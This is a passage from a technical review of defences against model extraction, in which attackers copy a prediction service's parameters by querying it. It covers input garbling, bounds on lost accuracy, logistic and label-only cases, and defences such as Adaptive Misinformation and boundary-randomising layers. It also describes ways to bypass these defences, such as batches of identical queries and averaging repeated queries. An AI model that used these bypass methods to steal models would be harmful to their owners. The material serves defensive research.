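This is Grana's function with γ = −0.2 and the other query in place of the noise, and the slope converges to 2.4. Unlike Grana's version, it can be bypassed if the service mixes queries only within one customer's batch. An attacker can fill the batch with copies of a single query and get the undefended answer, because mixing identical points changes nothing.

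### Tests on neural networks

Grana's evidence is limited to algebra and simulated data, with an attacker who uses least squares or maximum likelihood. Grana calls the work a proof of concept and suggests trying it on large non-linear models. Input garbling also requires inputs that can be multiplied by a number, such as age or income. Multiplying a postcode or a word by 1.2 doesn't give a meaningful input.

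Images are a natural candidate, because pixels are numbers and many of them hardly affect the prediction. *Neural Network Security*, published by Guiga and Roscoe in the same year as Grana's paper, reports a test of this idea on LeNet, a small image classifier with 62,006 parameters, trained on photographs in ten classes. Guiga and Roscoe used a visualisation method, Guided Grad-CAM, to score how much each pixel contributes to the network's prediction, and added random noise only to pixels scoring below a quarter of the maximum. They gave the attacker every parameter except the 850 in the last layer. Learning those amounts to a logistic regression on the previous layer's outputs, so the set-up is close to Grana's, except that the garbling passes through the earlier layers before it reaches the regression.

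The attacker sent roughly 5,000 random images and trained a last layer to reproduce the returned probabilities. Without noise, the distance between the estimated and true weights was 5.90, and the copy agreed with the original on 77% of test images. With noise, the distance rose to 24.25 and agreement fell to 34%. Only the rise in distance is informative, not its absolute size, because adding the same vector to every class's weights can change the distance without changing the probabilities.

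This protection substantially changed the predictions honest customers received. The defended network gave the same prediction as the undefended one on 82% of 2,000 images, only slightly better than the roughly 80% that Guiga and Roscoe got by adding noise to the whole image. A variant with a normalisation layer matched on 89.5% but protected its weights less, with the distance rising from 5.74 to 12.89. On VGG19, a much larger network, all five test images kept their predicted class at the same threshold, though the probability of the correct class for a coffee mug fell from 89% to 60%. At a threshold of 0.4, the network misclassified three of the five every time.

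Guiga and Roscoe did not test whether the error persisted with more queries, so their experiment does not establish a lasting bias like the one Grana derives. Some of the error probably would persist, because the noise in the main LeNet test had a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of only 0.1. Most of the noise was therefore a fixed brightening of the chosen pixels, which repeated queries cannot average away. Guiga and Roscoe also concede that their defence relies on the attacker sending random images. A network usually has low confidence on random images, so a small change easily flips its prediction, and an attacker who crafted the inputs might avoid the noise.

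In *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga (2021) altered the data inside the network rather than before it enters. They inserted extra layers that approximate a noisy identity mapping, which returns almost exactly what it receives. The network's predictions stay mostly unchanged, but an attacker trying to reconstruct it also has to work out the added layers.

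In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) tested Grana's defence on image classifiers that return only a predicted class and have between 5 million and 21 million parameters. They set its strength so that about 1% of the predicted classes changed, because they reasoned that customers would not accept much more. In most cases the copy's performance fell by no more than 1%, and they conclude that no current defence of this type protects image classifiers that return only labels. The 1% limit partly explains this result, since a copy trained on answers that are 99% correct should be nearly as good as one trained on the originals. They measured the copy's accuracy and its agreement with the target but did not compare the two models' parameters, so the test is not evidence for or against Grana's claim about parameters.

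Grana's garbling function applies to every query and has no detector, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as perturbing only queries the service has flagged as likely attacks. Some later defences single out unusual inputs. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) describes a defence for graph neural networks, which make predictions about networks of linked items. It corrupts the answers to queries whose structure looks unlike normal data, judging each query separately and keeping no record of past ones. It aims to make the attacker's copy less faithful, as does MeCo, a 2023 method that *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists among defences that change a model's training. MeCo combines a generator of input-dependent perturbations with training intended to make the model robust, and it targets attackers who have no real data and must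 invent their queries.

*Train to Defend* (2025) defends against cryptanalytic attacks, which recover a network's weights from its exact answers, by changing how the owner trains the network. The attacks extracted the parameters of unprotected networks in between 14 minutes and 4 hours, while protected networks withstood sustained periods of attack. This defence makes the extraction difficult to complete, whereas Grana's attacker completes it easily but gets the wrong number.

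## How much served accuracy does a given bias cost?

With one input, it takes only a few lines to work out how much accuracy honest customers lose for a given bias. Garbling adds γ(x + λε) to the input and therefore βγ(x + λε) to the answer. The prediction error is the average square of that addition:

σ² = E[(βγ)²(x + λε)²]
= (βγ)²(E[x²] + 2λE[xε] + λ²E[ε²])
= (βγ)²(Var x + λ²).

The middle term disappears because the service draws ε without regard to x, and E[x²] equals Var x because x averages zero. This is the second part of Grana's Proposition 1. (The proposition introduces the quantity as the root mean square error, but the formula gives the mean square.) The attacker's limiting error is D = βγ, so

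σ² = D²(Var x + λ²).

In the running example, where the secret model is y = 3x and Var x = 1, a bias of 0.6 costs 0.72 with λ = 1 and 0.36 with λ = 0. Doubling the bias quadruples the cost:

| γ | Slope the attacker finds | D | σ² with λ = 0 | σ² with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 2.88 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |

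The factor of four comes from squaring. In the units of the answers themselves, the typical error √σ² only doubles when the bias doubles.

In the bottom row with λ = 0, the prediction error is 9, which equals the variance of the undefended answers, so a customer would do as well to guess the average every time. At γ = −1 the service returns the average every time, and the attacker concludes that x has no effect. With one input, an owner who wants to hide the direction of an effect by reversing the sign of the slope has to serve predictions that are less accurate than guessing the average.

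*Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (2020) proposes another defence for regression models and measures protection by the relative error in each coefficient, which for Grana's defence is |γ|. Equal relative errors don't reduce accuracy equally. If the inputs are uncorrelated and λ = 0, overstating a weight β by a fraction γ adds γ²β²Var x to the mean squared error, which is γ² times the variance that the input contributes to the answers. For a given relative error, accuracy therefore falls most when the defence hides the weight of the input that contributes most to the answers, which is probably the weight the owner most wants to hide.

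The loss of accuracy is also uneven across customers, because the stretch alters extreme inputs most. If x is normally distributed and λ = 0, the 5% of customers more than two standard deviations from the average receive 26% of the squared error.

Noise reduces served accuracy without adding to the limiting bias. Grana acknowledges that λ = 0 looks like the obvious choice, but argues for noise first because it increases the attacker's error when queries are few. However, the owner could give up the same accuracy to add bias instead. At a prediction error of 0.72, setting λ = 0 allows a bias of 0.85, and the attacker's squared error is 0.72 from the second query onwards. With λ = 1, the attacker's squared error averages 0.72 after four random queries and then falls towards 0.36, so from the fourth query onwards noise is never better than bias at the same prediction error. Grana's other reasons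 are that noise makes the defended service harder to copy and gives a strategic attacker more to guess.

### A floor under the cost

If an attacker fits a linear model by least squares to queries that look like the customers' own, no other garbling function or rule that alters the outputs can create the same bias with a smaller loss of served accuracy. Grana does not derive this lower bound. The derivation below is this reference's own and relies only on standard properties of least squares.

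Let f be a linear model with K inputs whose covariance matrix is Σ. The served answer to a query x is f(x) + δ, where the perturbation δ can depend on x in any way and can include randomness. Honest customers and the attacker draw their inputs from the same distribution.

*Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) defines least-squares slopes without assuming that the true relationship is linear. With unlimited data, the attacker's least-squares fit converges to the best linear approximation to the answers, averaged over the inputs that occur. The residual is uncorrelated with every input, however the answers were produced. Since f is already linear, it goes into the fit unchanged, so the attacker's bias vector b, with one entry for each weight, is the set of slopes in the best linear approximation to δ.

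That splits the perturbation into three parts:

δ = a + bᵀ(x − m) + r,

where a is the average perturbation, m is the average input, and r is a remainder that averages zero and is uncorrelated with every input. Squaring and averaging removes the cross terms, which leaves

σ² = a² + bᵀΣb + E[r²] ≥ bᵀΣb.

For one input bᵀΣb is b²Var x. For two inputs it is

b₁²Var x₁ + b₂²Var x₂ + 2b₁b₂Cov(x₁, x₂).

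Only the middle term of the perturbation, bᵀ(x − m), changes the attacker's slopes. A defence therefore reaches the floor only if a and r are both zero. Garbling with λ = 0 achieves this, provided the owner stretches each input around its average and sets γᵢ = bᵢ/βᵢ. Any noise goes into r and increases the accuracy loss. Stretching without centring adds to a, which can increase the loss more than noise does. In the earlier example of mortgage applicants' ages, it makes the accuracy loss 17 times as large for the same slope bias.

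The choice γᵢ = bᵢ/βᵢ fails when the model does not use input i, because βᵢ is then zero. The owner can still bias that weight by adding a multiple of the unused input to one the model does use. If the service replaces x₁ with x₁ + cx₂, the second input appears to have a weight of β₁c, and the service loses no more accuracy than the floor.

The next table sets several perturbations of the running example against the floor.

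| Perturbation | Bias in the slope | Floor | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbling, γ = 0.2, λ = 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Garbling, γ = 0.2, λ = 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Answering one query in five as if a random customer had sent it | −0.6 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| Rounding to the nearest ten | −1.0 | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| Independent noise of variance 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |

The minimum prediction error for a given bias also implies a maximum bias for a given prediction error. If the running example's service has a prediction error of 0.36, no design can push this attacker's slope more than 0.6 from the truth. The inequality also holds for any finite batch of queries, using the average squared perturbation and covariances computed from that batch, because a regression's fitted values can't have a larger sum of squares than the values it is fitted to. Correlating the noise across answers or tailoring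 it to the batch therefore can't avoid the limit.

*Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) uses bᵀΣb as the average squared gap between the predictions of an estimated linear model and those of the true one. *Prediction Risk and Estimation Risk of the Ridgeless Least Squares Estimator* (2023) compares it with the plain squared distance between the two models' weights and notes that the two measures are equal when Σ is the identity matrix, meaning the inputs are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Both papers study errors that come from fitting models to data, whereas here the owner adds the error on purpose. An attacker who wants the parameters cares about the plain distance, while customers care about bᵀΣb. When the inputs are correlated, the owner can make the plain distance large and keep bᵀΣb small.

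### Two inputs that move together

Grana's Proposition 4 extends the prediction-error formula to two inputs, each with its own garbling strength. The bias in each weight is still bᵢ = βᵢγᵢ. Without noise, the prediction error is the two-input expression above, so it equals the floor. The covariance term can make this error larger or smaller than the sum of the errors from biasing each weight alone.

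Take a model y = 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ whose inputs both have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.9. Stretching both inputs by a fifth gives biases of (0.3, 0.3), and the attacker's estimates settle at 1.8 and 1.8. The cost is

0.09 + 0.09 + 2 × 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.342.

Now let the owner stretch the first input by a fifth and shrink the second by a fifth. The biases are (0.3, −0.3), and the estimates settle at 1.8 and 1.2. Each weight is as wrong as before, but the cost is

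0.09 + 0.09 − 2 × 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.018,

which is 19 times less.

The second defence loses less accuracy because it overstates one weight and understates the other, and these errors cancel when the two inputs are similar. A customer with x₁ = x₂ = 1 should get 3. The first defence returns 3.6 and the second returns exactly 3. A customer with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 should get 0. The first defence returns 0 and the second returns 0.6. With a correlation of 0.9, the first kind of customer is common and the second is rare, since a gap of 2 between the inputs is about four and a half standard deviations from the average gap.

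Grana makes the same point about signs. The owner decides how far to distort each weight, then picks the signs of γ₁ and γ₂ so that the covariance term is negative. The choice of signs doesn't change the relative error in each weight. If both weights are positive and the inputs are positively correlated, the owner overstates one weight and understates the other.

More generally, the accuracy lost to a bias depends on how much the customers' inputs vary along its direction. In the example, the two inputs have a variance of 1.9 along the direction in which they rise together and 0.1 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. The two bias vectors have the same squared length, 0.18, and multiplying it by 1.9 or 0.1 gives the two losses in accuracy. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) describes the same effect in the theory of fitting, where the covariance weights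 directions in parameter space differently.

With a budget of 0.36, the owner could bias the two weights by 0.31 each in the same direction or by 1.34 each in opposite directions. The opposite biases give estimates of 2.84 and 0.16, so the attacker would conclude that the second input hardly matters. But the estimates still sum to 3, so the attacker can correctly predict the effect of raising both inputs by one unit. These biases hide only the effect of changing one input relative to the other, which rarely happens in customers' data.

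In the limiting case, every customer's two inputs are equal, and a bias of (d, −d) in the weights does not reduce the accuracy of customers' predictions. An attacker who sends unequal inputs to separate the two weights would get precise but wrong estimates.

An owner who wants to protect just one weight, such as the effect of an advertisement, loses the least accuracy by changing the other weights to offset part of the distortion. Suppose the model has two inputs with unit variance and correlation 0.9. If the owner biases the first weight by d, the best change to the second is −0.9d, which reduces the added mean squared error from d² to 0.19d². The 0.19 is the share of the first input's variance that the second input can't predict. So if a firm shows its advertisement mostly to people with a particular browsing history, and the model also uses that history, the owner can hide the advertisement's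 effect with little loss of accuracy. If the firm shows it to people at random, no other input predicts exposure, so changing the other weights doesn't reduce the error.

### The attacker's difficulty in the same directions

A regression estimates each weight from the variation in its input that the other inputs don't share, which is small when the inputs are strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/0.19, or about 5.3, times what it would be with uncorrelated inputs. The same factor of 0.19 reduces the owner's loss of accuracy. An attacker who draws queries from the customers' distribution and gets noisy answers will therefore be least precise about the combinations of weights that the owner can bias with the least loss of accuracy.

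This makes a bias with a small accuracy loss less useful against an attacker who makes few queries. Suppose the answers carry independent noise with a variance of 0.36. For a bias along one of the two directions above, the attacker's random error shrinks to the size of the bias after roughly 0.36 divided by the accuracy loss. This takes about one query for the bias with a loss of 0.342 and about 20 queries for the one with a loss of 0.018. Until then, the attacker's estimates are so scattered that the bias adds little to their error. In general, a bias with a tenth of the accuracy loss takes ten times as many queries to become the main source of the attacker's error.

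Attackers can shorten this wait by sending inputs such as (5, −5), which customers never send, to measure the difference between the weights with little random error. The stretch applies to these inputs too, so the attackers' estimates still converge to 1.8 and 1.2. The owner's loss of accuracy stays at 0.018 because honest customers still send correlated inputs.

The owner also takes a risk, because the bias's effect on accuracy depends on who the customers are. If the service attracts new customers whose two inputs vary independently, the prediction error added by the (0.3, −0.3) bias rises from 0.018 to 0.18, and the owner could not detect the change from the service's answers alone.

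### One random draw or one for each input

Proposition 4 also contains a noise term, λ²(b₁ + b₂)², which adds the biases before squaring them. This is correct only if the service makes a single random draw ε for each query and uses it to garble both inputs. Grana's description of the garbling function has the service perturb each input independently, and in that case the noise term should be λ²(b₁² + b₂²). A footnote gives a formula for K inputs that does have this form:

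σ² = bᵀΣb + λ²(b₁² + … + b_K²).

The proposition and the footnote therefore describe two different defences, and the difference is large when the biases have opposite signs.

| Biases | No noise | λ = 1, one shared draw | λ = 1, independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.342 | 0.702 | 0.522 |
| (0.3, −0.3) | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.198 |

With a shared draw and opposite biases, the noise cancels out of the answer. The service appears to lose little accuracy, but it also becomes deterministic, so the owner gets none of the benefits that Grana wants from λ. With independent draws, the noise remains and reduces accuracy ten times as much as the bias does. An owner who wants both the smaller loss from correlated inputs and some noise in the answers has to accept a separate loss of accuracy for the noise. The attacker's limiting error is the same in all three columns.

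### Where the floor gives way

The floor depends on the assumptions that customers and the attacker send similar inputs, that the attacker uses least squares, and that the model's answers are linear in its inputs.

If attackers and customers send different inputs, an owner can perturb the answers to inputs that attackers send but customers rarely do. Suppose the running example's service returns 3x when x is between −3 and 3 and 3.6x outside that range. An attacker who sends queries at −10 and 10 gets a slope of 3.6. Customers with normally distributed inputs face a prediction error of about 0.011, compared with the floor of 0.36 that applies when the inputs match. An attacker who queries only between −3 and 3 gets the secret model's exact answers, so the perturbation gives no protection.

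Buja and colleagues show that least-squares slopes depend on where the inputs lie if and only if the average answer is a non-linear function of the inputs. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) illustrates this with a single curve whose best-fitting line differs between two sets of inputs, and *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the idea to other types of regression. A uniform stretch keeps the average answer linear, so its bias is the same for every attacker. Defences that make it non-linear can lose less accuracy for the same bias, but the amount of bias then depends on the attacker's choice of queries.

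The floor on customers' accuracy loss falls gradually as their inputs diverge from the attacker's. If no input is more than ten times as common among the attacker's queries as among the customers', the customers' loss is still at least a tenth of the floor calculated from the attacker's inputs. The floor disappears only when the attacker sends inputs that customers almost never send.

Researchers disagree about whether attackers' queries resemble those of honest users. Wang and colleagues assume for most of their theorems that both groups draw queries from the same distribution. Kariyappa (2020), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks With Adaptive Misinformation*, found that an image classifier was usually confident about ordinary test images but much less confident about queries from two attacks, one using photographs from another data set and the other using synthetic images. *Defending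 against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) still assumes that attack queries are likely to look unlike the owner's private data. *MISLEADER* (2025) drops this assumption, so the owner has to treat all queries alike. That approach is safer for a simple model with a few numerical inputs, because realistic ages and incomes are easy to make up, while realistic photographs of the right kind take more effort to obtain.

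A different estimator can also bring the prediction error below the floor, even with identical inputs. Suppose the service returns 3.6x on a random 51% of queries and 3x on the rest. An attacker who minimises the sum of absolute gaps follows the majority and converges to 3.6, whereas least squares would converge to about 3.31. The prediction error is 0.18, half the floor for a bias of 0.6. Attackers choose their own estimator, so an owner can't rely on them using this one. Wang and colleagues give a more elaborate example, Order Disguise, which targets attackers who use the data to select a polynomial's degree.

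With a non-linear model, the same change in a parameter can alter the prediction a great deal for some customers and hardly at all for others, so the loss of accuracy can be far smaller in probabilities than in log-odds. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu, 2026) studies services that use a linear model to predict costs or benefits but return only the best decision, not the predictions. A video service, for example, might predict how likely a user is to click on each of five types of video and return only the recommended mix. Many different predictions lead to the same decision, but the decision changes at certain boundaries, and attackers can learn the model by querying near them.

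The defence alters answers only when the predicted cost vector is within an angle ε of a boundary between decisions. The service then picks at random from the decisions on either side, and repeats that choice whenever the same set of options comes up. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the customers' average loss, measured as the extra predicted cost of the decisions they receive, is at most proportional to ε. They also prove a lower bound on the error of an attacker who fits the altered decisions as though they were optimal, and this bound never falls as ε grows.

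A loss that grows at most linearly in ε can't be compared directly with Grana's quadratic rate, because ε measures the width of the altered zone, not the attacker's error. If predictions are spread smoothly around the boundaries, then for small ε the number of altered answers and the loss on each should both be roughly proportional to ε, so the actual loss should grow roughly as ε². The guaranteed attacker error should grow roughly as ε² for the same reason, so the loss should be roughly proportional to it. Both measures use unsquared errors, and in Grana's linear case the typical unsquared error is also proportional to the bias.

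In simulations with ε = 0.0015, three attacks, each using 3,000 queries, had higher median errors than against an undefended service. Their errors were still falling as queries increased, so the simulations don't show whether the defence leaves a permanent bias. Elmachtoub and colleagues leave attackers who explicitly model the defence to future work.

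## Is bias cheaper in a non-linear model, or when only some answers are altered?

In a linear model, biasing the attacker's slope requires a minimum loss of accuracy, as long as attackers and customers send similar inputs. In a logistic model, the loss can be smaller than that minimum, because a probability hardly changes with the input once it is close to 0 or 1. Grana's garbling function moves extreme inputs the most, where the logistic curve is nearly flat.

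### The logistic case

Take a logistic service with α = 0 and β = 3, and garble its inputs with γ = 0.2 and no noise. The service then works from log-odds of 3.6x instead of 3x. An attacker who converts the answers to log-odds finds a slope of 3.6, so D = 0.6, as in the linear case. Customers see much smaller changes:

| x | Undefended probability | Served probability | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
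| 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.858 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.973 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.9975 | 0.9993 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.99988 | 0.99998 | 6.0 |

At x = 3, the bias raises the probability by a hundredth of a percentage point but raises the odds about sixfold, from roughly 8,100 to 1 to 49,000 to 1. If customers' inputs are normally distributed with variance 1, the mean squared prediction error in probabilities is about 0.0007, or half a per cent of the variance of the undefended answers. In the linear model y = 3x, the same bias gives an error of 0.36, or 4% of the variance of 9.

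Grana shows the effect in a simulation with α = 2, β = 3, λ = 1 and Var x = 8.3. As γ grows, the prediction error in log-odds rises quadratically, while the error in probabilities stays so small that Grana calls it negligible. At γ = 0.2, the formula for the linear case gives a mean squared error of 3.3 in log-odds. For normally distributed inputs, the mean squared error in probabilities is about 0.003, which means a typical error of five or six percentage points. The wide spread of inputs helps the defender, because it gives about three quarters of customers a probability below 5% or above 95%, where a change in log-odds has little effect on the probability.

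Because α is non-zero, stretching the input around its average also moves the point where the probability crosses one half. In Grana's example, without the noise, that point moves from x = −0.67 to x = −0.56, and about 1.5% of customers end up on the other side of it. An owner can avoid this by stretching around the crossing point −α/β instead. The served log-odds are then exactly 1.2 times the true ones, so nobody's yes-or-no decision at the 50% mark changes. The attacker overestimates both α and β by a fifth but still gets their ratio right, since the crossing point hasn't moved.

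How much the defence harms customers depends on how they use the probability. A lender who only needs to know whether default is more likely than not loses nothing, but one who sets interest rates to cover expected losses loses a lot. For an applicant at x = −1, the service reports a default risk of 2.7% when the model's own estimate is 4.7%, so the lender undercharges by more than 40%. At x = −3 the reported risk is 2 in 100,000 instead of 12, and an insurer who relied on it would set aside a sixth of what the model recommends. Neither mistake adds much to the squared error in the probability, because the reported and original risks are both close to zero. Anyone who deals in rare events (insurers, fraud investigators, doctors screening for an uncommon disease) needs accurate odds, so the bias does them as much harm as in the linear model.

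Grana attributes the result to the form of the garbling function. A function that moved inputs most where the curve is steepest would affect the probabilities very differently.

### How the attacker fits the curve

Grana notes that, in the linear case, an attacker who switches from least squares to maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed answers most probable, reaches the same limit. For the logistic model, Grana considers only an attacker who converts the answers to log-odds. The calculation below, which is not in Grana's paper, suggests that an attacker using a different method would reach a different limit when λ is above zero.

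With γ = 0.2 and λ = 1, the served log-odds are 3.6x + 0.6ε, and regressing them on x still gives a slope of 3.6 in the limit. If the attacker instead fits a logistic curve directly to the returned probabilities by maximum likelihood, the fit depends on the average probability at each x, which the noise in the input pulls toward 0.5. At x = 1 the average is 0.969, compared with 0.973 without noise.

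Write s for the logistic function and s′ for its steepness. When α = 0 and the queries are symmetric around zero, the fitted slope b satisfies

E[x · s(3.6x + 0.6ε)] = E[x · s(bx)].

If the queries are normal with variance 1, a standard identity for normal variables turns this into

3.6 · E[s′(√13.32 · Z)] = b · E[s′(bZ)],

where Z is standard normal and 13.32 is 3.6² + 0.6². Solving numerically gives b ≈ 3.40. A common approximation, 3.6/√(1 + 0.35 × 0.6²), gives 3.39. This attacker's limiting error is therefore about 0.4 instead of 0.6, so the noise has removed a third of the bias that the owner wanted.

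More noise removes more of the bias from stretching. At λ ≈ 1.9 the flattening cancels the stretch, and the maximum-likelihood attacker converges to 3, the true slope, while both the stretch and the noise still reduce the accuracy of the owner's predictions. The limit also depends on the queries, because the averaged curve isn't exactly logistic. Queries close to x = 0 give about 3.3, and very large ones give nearly 3.6. An owner who wants noise would do better to shrink the input than to stretch it, because shrinking and noise both lower the maximum-likelihood estimate. With γ = −0.2 and λ = 1, the log-odds regression settles at 2.4 and maximum likelihood at about 2.3. Shrinking makes customers' predictions somewhat less accurate, with an error of 0.0012 before noise compared with 0.0007 for stretching.

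### Altering answers to unusual queries

If a bias does little harm where customers don't notice it, an owner might go further and answer most queries truthfully. Several defences do this, and they differ in which answers they alter.

Adaptive Misinformation, the 2020 defence for image classifiers by Kariyappa, alters the answers to queries that look unlike the model's training data. It has three parts. The first is a detector, which takes the model's highest class probability as a sign of how familiar the image is. To sharpen the signal, the owner also trains the model on unrelated images and teaches it to spread its probability evenly over the classes for them. The second is a misinformation model, trained to give the correct class as little probability as possible. The third is a switch. The service returns

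(1 − w) × (true answer) + w × (misinformation), with w = 1/(1 + e^(1000(m − τ))),

where m is the highest class probability and τ is a threshold. The factor of 1,000 makes the change abrupt. A query whose top probability is 0.005 above the threshold gets an answer that is more than 99% truthful, and one that falls 0.005 below gets almost pure misinformation. Raising τ catches more attack queries and also misleads more customers.

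Kariyappa tested the defence against an attacker who sent 50,000 images from an unrelated data set and trained a copy on the answers. On a task with 17 kinds of flower, the undefended model was 98.2% accurate. With the threshold set so that the service was about 91% accurate, the copy was 14.3% accurate. Under Prediction Poisoning, an earlier defence that perturbs every answer, the copy was 63.6% accurate at the same service accuracy. The advantage over Prediction Poisoning was smaller on average against a second attack, which starts from 150 genuine images and generates variations on them. When that attacker used only the top class of each answer, the two defences were about equally good.

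Prediction Poisoning did badly at high settings because its altered answers stayed correlated with the true ones. On the flowers and handwritten digits datasets, the copy was still about 50% accurate even when the service's own accuracy had fallen to zero. Answers from an unrelated misinformation model don't reveal the true ones in this way. Kariyappa also concedes that these defences don't suit customers who rely on the reported confidence.

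The detector would work badly on a simple logistic model, because confidence there depends on distance from the decision boundary, not on whether an input is unusual. With α = 0, β = 3 and a threshold of 0.9, the service would mislead every customer with x between −0.73 and 0.73, which is more than half of them if x is standard normal. An attacker who sent x = 1 and x = 2 would get truthful answers to both.

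### Altering labels near the decision boundary

Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019) took the opposite approach in *BDPL*, a boundary differentially private layer for services that return only a yes-or-no label. Attackers locate the model's decision boundary by searching for pairs of nearby inputs with different labels, while most customers' inputs lie far from it. The layer therefore randomises labels only for inputs within a distance Δ of the boundary.

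To find out whether a query is in this zone, the service moves each input up and then down by Δ and checks whether the label changes. With d inputs this takes 2d extra predictions. If any label changes, the service flips the original label with probability

1/2 − √(e^(2ε) − 1)/(2 + 2e^ε),

where ε (here a privacy setting, unrelated to Grana's random draw) controls how random the answer is. At ε = 0.01 it flips about 46% of the labels in the zone. It stores each answer and returns the same one if the exact query comes back.

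The privacy guarantee applies to pairs of queries in the zone. Whatever two labels an attacker sees, the odds that the true labels agree stay between e^(−ε) and e^ε, or 0.99 and 1.01 at this setting. The attacker therefore learns almost nothing from two answers about whether the boundary runs between the two queries.

Zheng and colleagues tested the layer on logistic regression and on a small neural network, using records of mushrooms (edible or poisonous) and of adults (income above or below $50,000). With Δ = 1/8 on inputs scaled to run from −1 to 1, and ε = 0.01, the copy's agreement with the original on queries in the zone fell by up to 12%. The service left over 80% of labels unflipped in every combination except logistic regression on the income data. Compared with a layer that flips labels at random everywhere and gives the copy the same overall agreement with the original, the boundary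 layer reduced agreement inside the zone by 5% to 7% more. Widening the zone had a larger effect than making the answers more random.

In most of these tests the copy stopped improving before 5,000 queries, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the protection is permanent. The guarantee doesn't support that conclusion for attackers who combine many answers. Queries on the positive side of the boundary get a positive label about 53.5% of the time, and those on the negative side about 46.5%. Because the stored answers prevent only exact repetition, an attacker can send 1,000 slightly different queries to each side of a suspected boundary and expect to see a gap of 7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.2.

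Yan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, attacked the layer by repeating queries and averaging the answers. They start with the few queries that would solve an undefended linear or logistic model and keep doubling the number of copies of each until the averages are precise enough. With the layer set to Δ = 1/8 and ε = 1, the extracted models agreed with the originals on more than 80% of inputs in all four data sets, close to the result without protection. Averaging would not help against the original design, in which the service stores its answers and returns the same label to every copy of a query. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* therefore overstates the result for that design when it concludes that this attack broke the layer.

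### When the labels carry no information

If a service answers queries in some region by flipping a fair coin, the labels there are useless to an attacker, however many they collect. Xian, Hong and Ding (2022) analyse this defence in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*. Suppose the region contains a share 2q of all queries. Honest customers get a wrong label half the time there, so their overall error rate is q. Suppose also that the owner could have used a second model that gives the opposite label throughout the region and the same label everywhere else. Both models fit the answers equally well, so an attacker can only guess between them. Half the time the guess is wrong and the copy is wrong on the whole region, so the attacker's average error is also q. The defence therefore reduces the attacker's accuracy by exactly as much as the customers'.

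Xian and colleagues give the boundary layer as an example, but it is poorly suited to a linear model because no straight boundary reverses the labels on both sides of the true one at once. The owner would have to put the coin-flip region on one side, between the true boundary and a parallel line. An attacker would then see a strip of mixed labels and be unable to tell which edge is the real boundary.

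Other alterations can favour either the service or the attacker. Xian and colleagues also tried distorting the inputs of a linear classifier with a sine wave, replacing u with m·sin(ωu) before prediction. In one set-up, when the attacker's queries fell evenly on both sides of the boundary, the service was right 86% of the time and the copy 92%, so the defence hurt customers more than the attacker. In another, with a gentler wave and queries mostly on one side, the service was right 98% of the time and the copy 90%. The copy's error rate was five times the service's, but this depended on the attacker choosing lopsided queries.

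### Altering decisions near a tie

Elmachtoub and colleagues extend the boundary idea to services that return only the best decision, such as a recommended mix of videos. The service multiplies a customer's features x by a secret matrix P to predict a list of costs (for videos, the negative of predicted clicks), then returns the allowed option with the lowest predicted cost. A classifier that returns only its top class is a special case.

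Multiplying all the predicted costs by the same positive number doesn't change the best decision, so an attacker can at best recover P up to scale. Elmachtoub and colleagues therefore measure the attacker's error as the angle between the true and estimated cost lists. They prove that the decisions across all possible customers determine P up to scale when the rules have a suitable geometry, as they do when all the options share a budget. If the service instead accepts or rejects each option separately, with no shared limit, the decisions reveal only the sign of each cost, so an attacker can't learn the relative sizes of the costs even if the service has no defence.

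Their attack alternates between fitting a matrix to the decisions seen so far and querying customers for whom the fitted matrix predicts a near tie. On simulated problems, it brought the median error close to zero within three rounds.

The defence randomises decisions only within an angle ε of a boundary. The candidates are the best decision and any decision across a single boundary that would be optimal for some cost list within ε of the true one. The service stores its random choice under the set of candidates, so a later customer with the same candidates gets the same answer, even if their features differ.

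This makes the storage rule more powerful than the boundary-layer rule, which gives each new input near the boundary a fresh random label. When only two decisions are close, a single random draw fixes the answer for every input in the zone between them. In effect, the boundary moves by ε in one direction and stays there. An attacker who searches for the boundary locates it precisely but in the wrong place, much as Grana's attacker finds 3.6.

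Customers lose little because the service alters only near ties. Suppose that it must choose one of two options and predicts costs of 1.000 and 1.001. These lie about 0.0005 radians from a tie, and choosing the wrong option costs an extra 0.001. Elmachtoub and colleagues call this extra cost regret, and their upper bound on its average is

L · ε · E‖Px‖,

where L is the largest distance between two decisions and ‖Px‖ is the length of the predicted cost list. The reasoning takes two steps. The returned decision is optimal for some cost list within ε of the true one, and a small rotation of the costs can change the ranking of two decisions only if they were nearly equal to begin with.

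The lower bound on the attacker's error applies if the attacker's model reproduces the defended decisions for almost every customer. The average error is then at least

E[ψ(x)(1 − 1/|W(x)|)],

where |W(x)| is the number of candidate decisions for customer x, and ψ(x) is the angle between the true costs and the nearest boundary. An attacker who treats an altered decision as optimal must put the predicted costs on the wrong side of a boundary, and the error is at least the distance to it.

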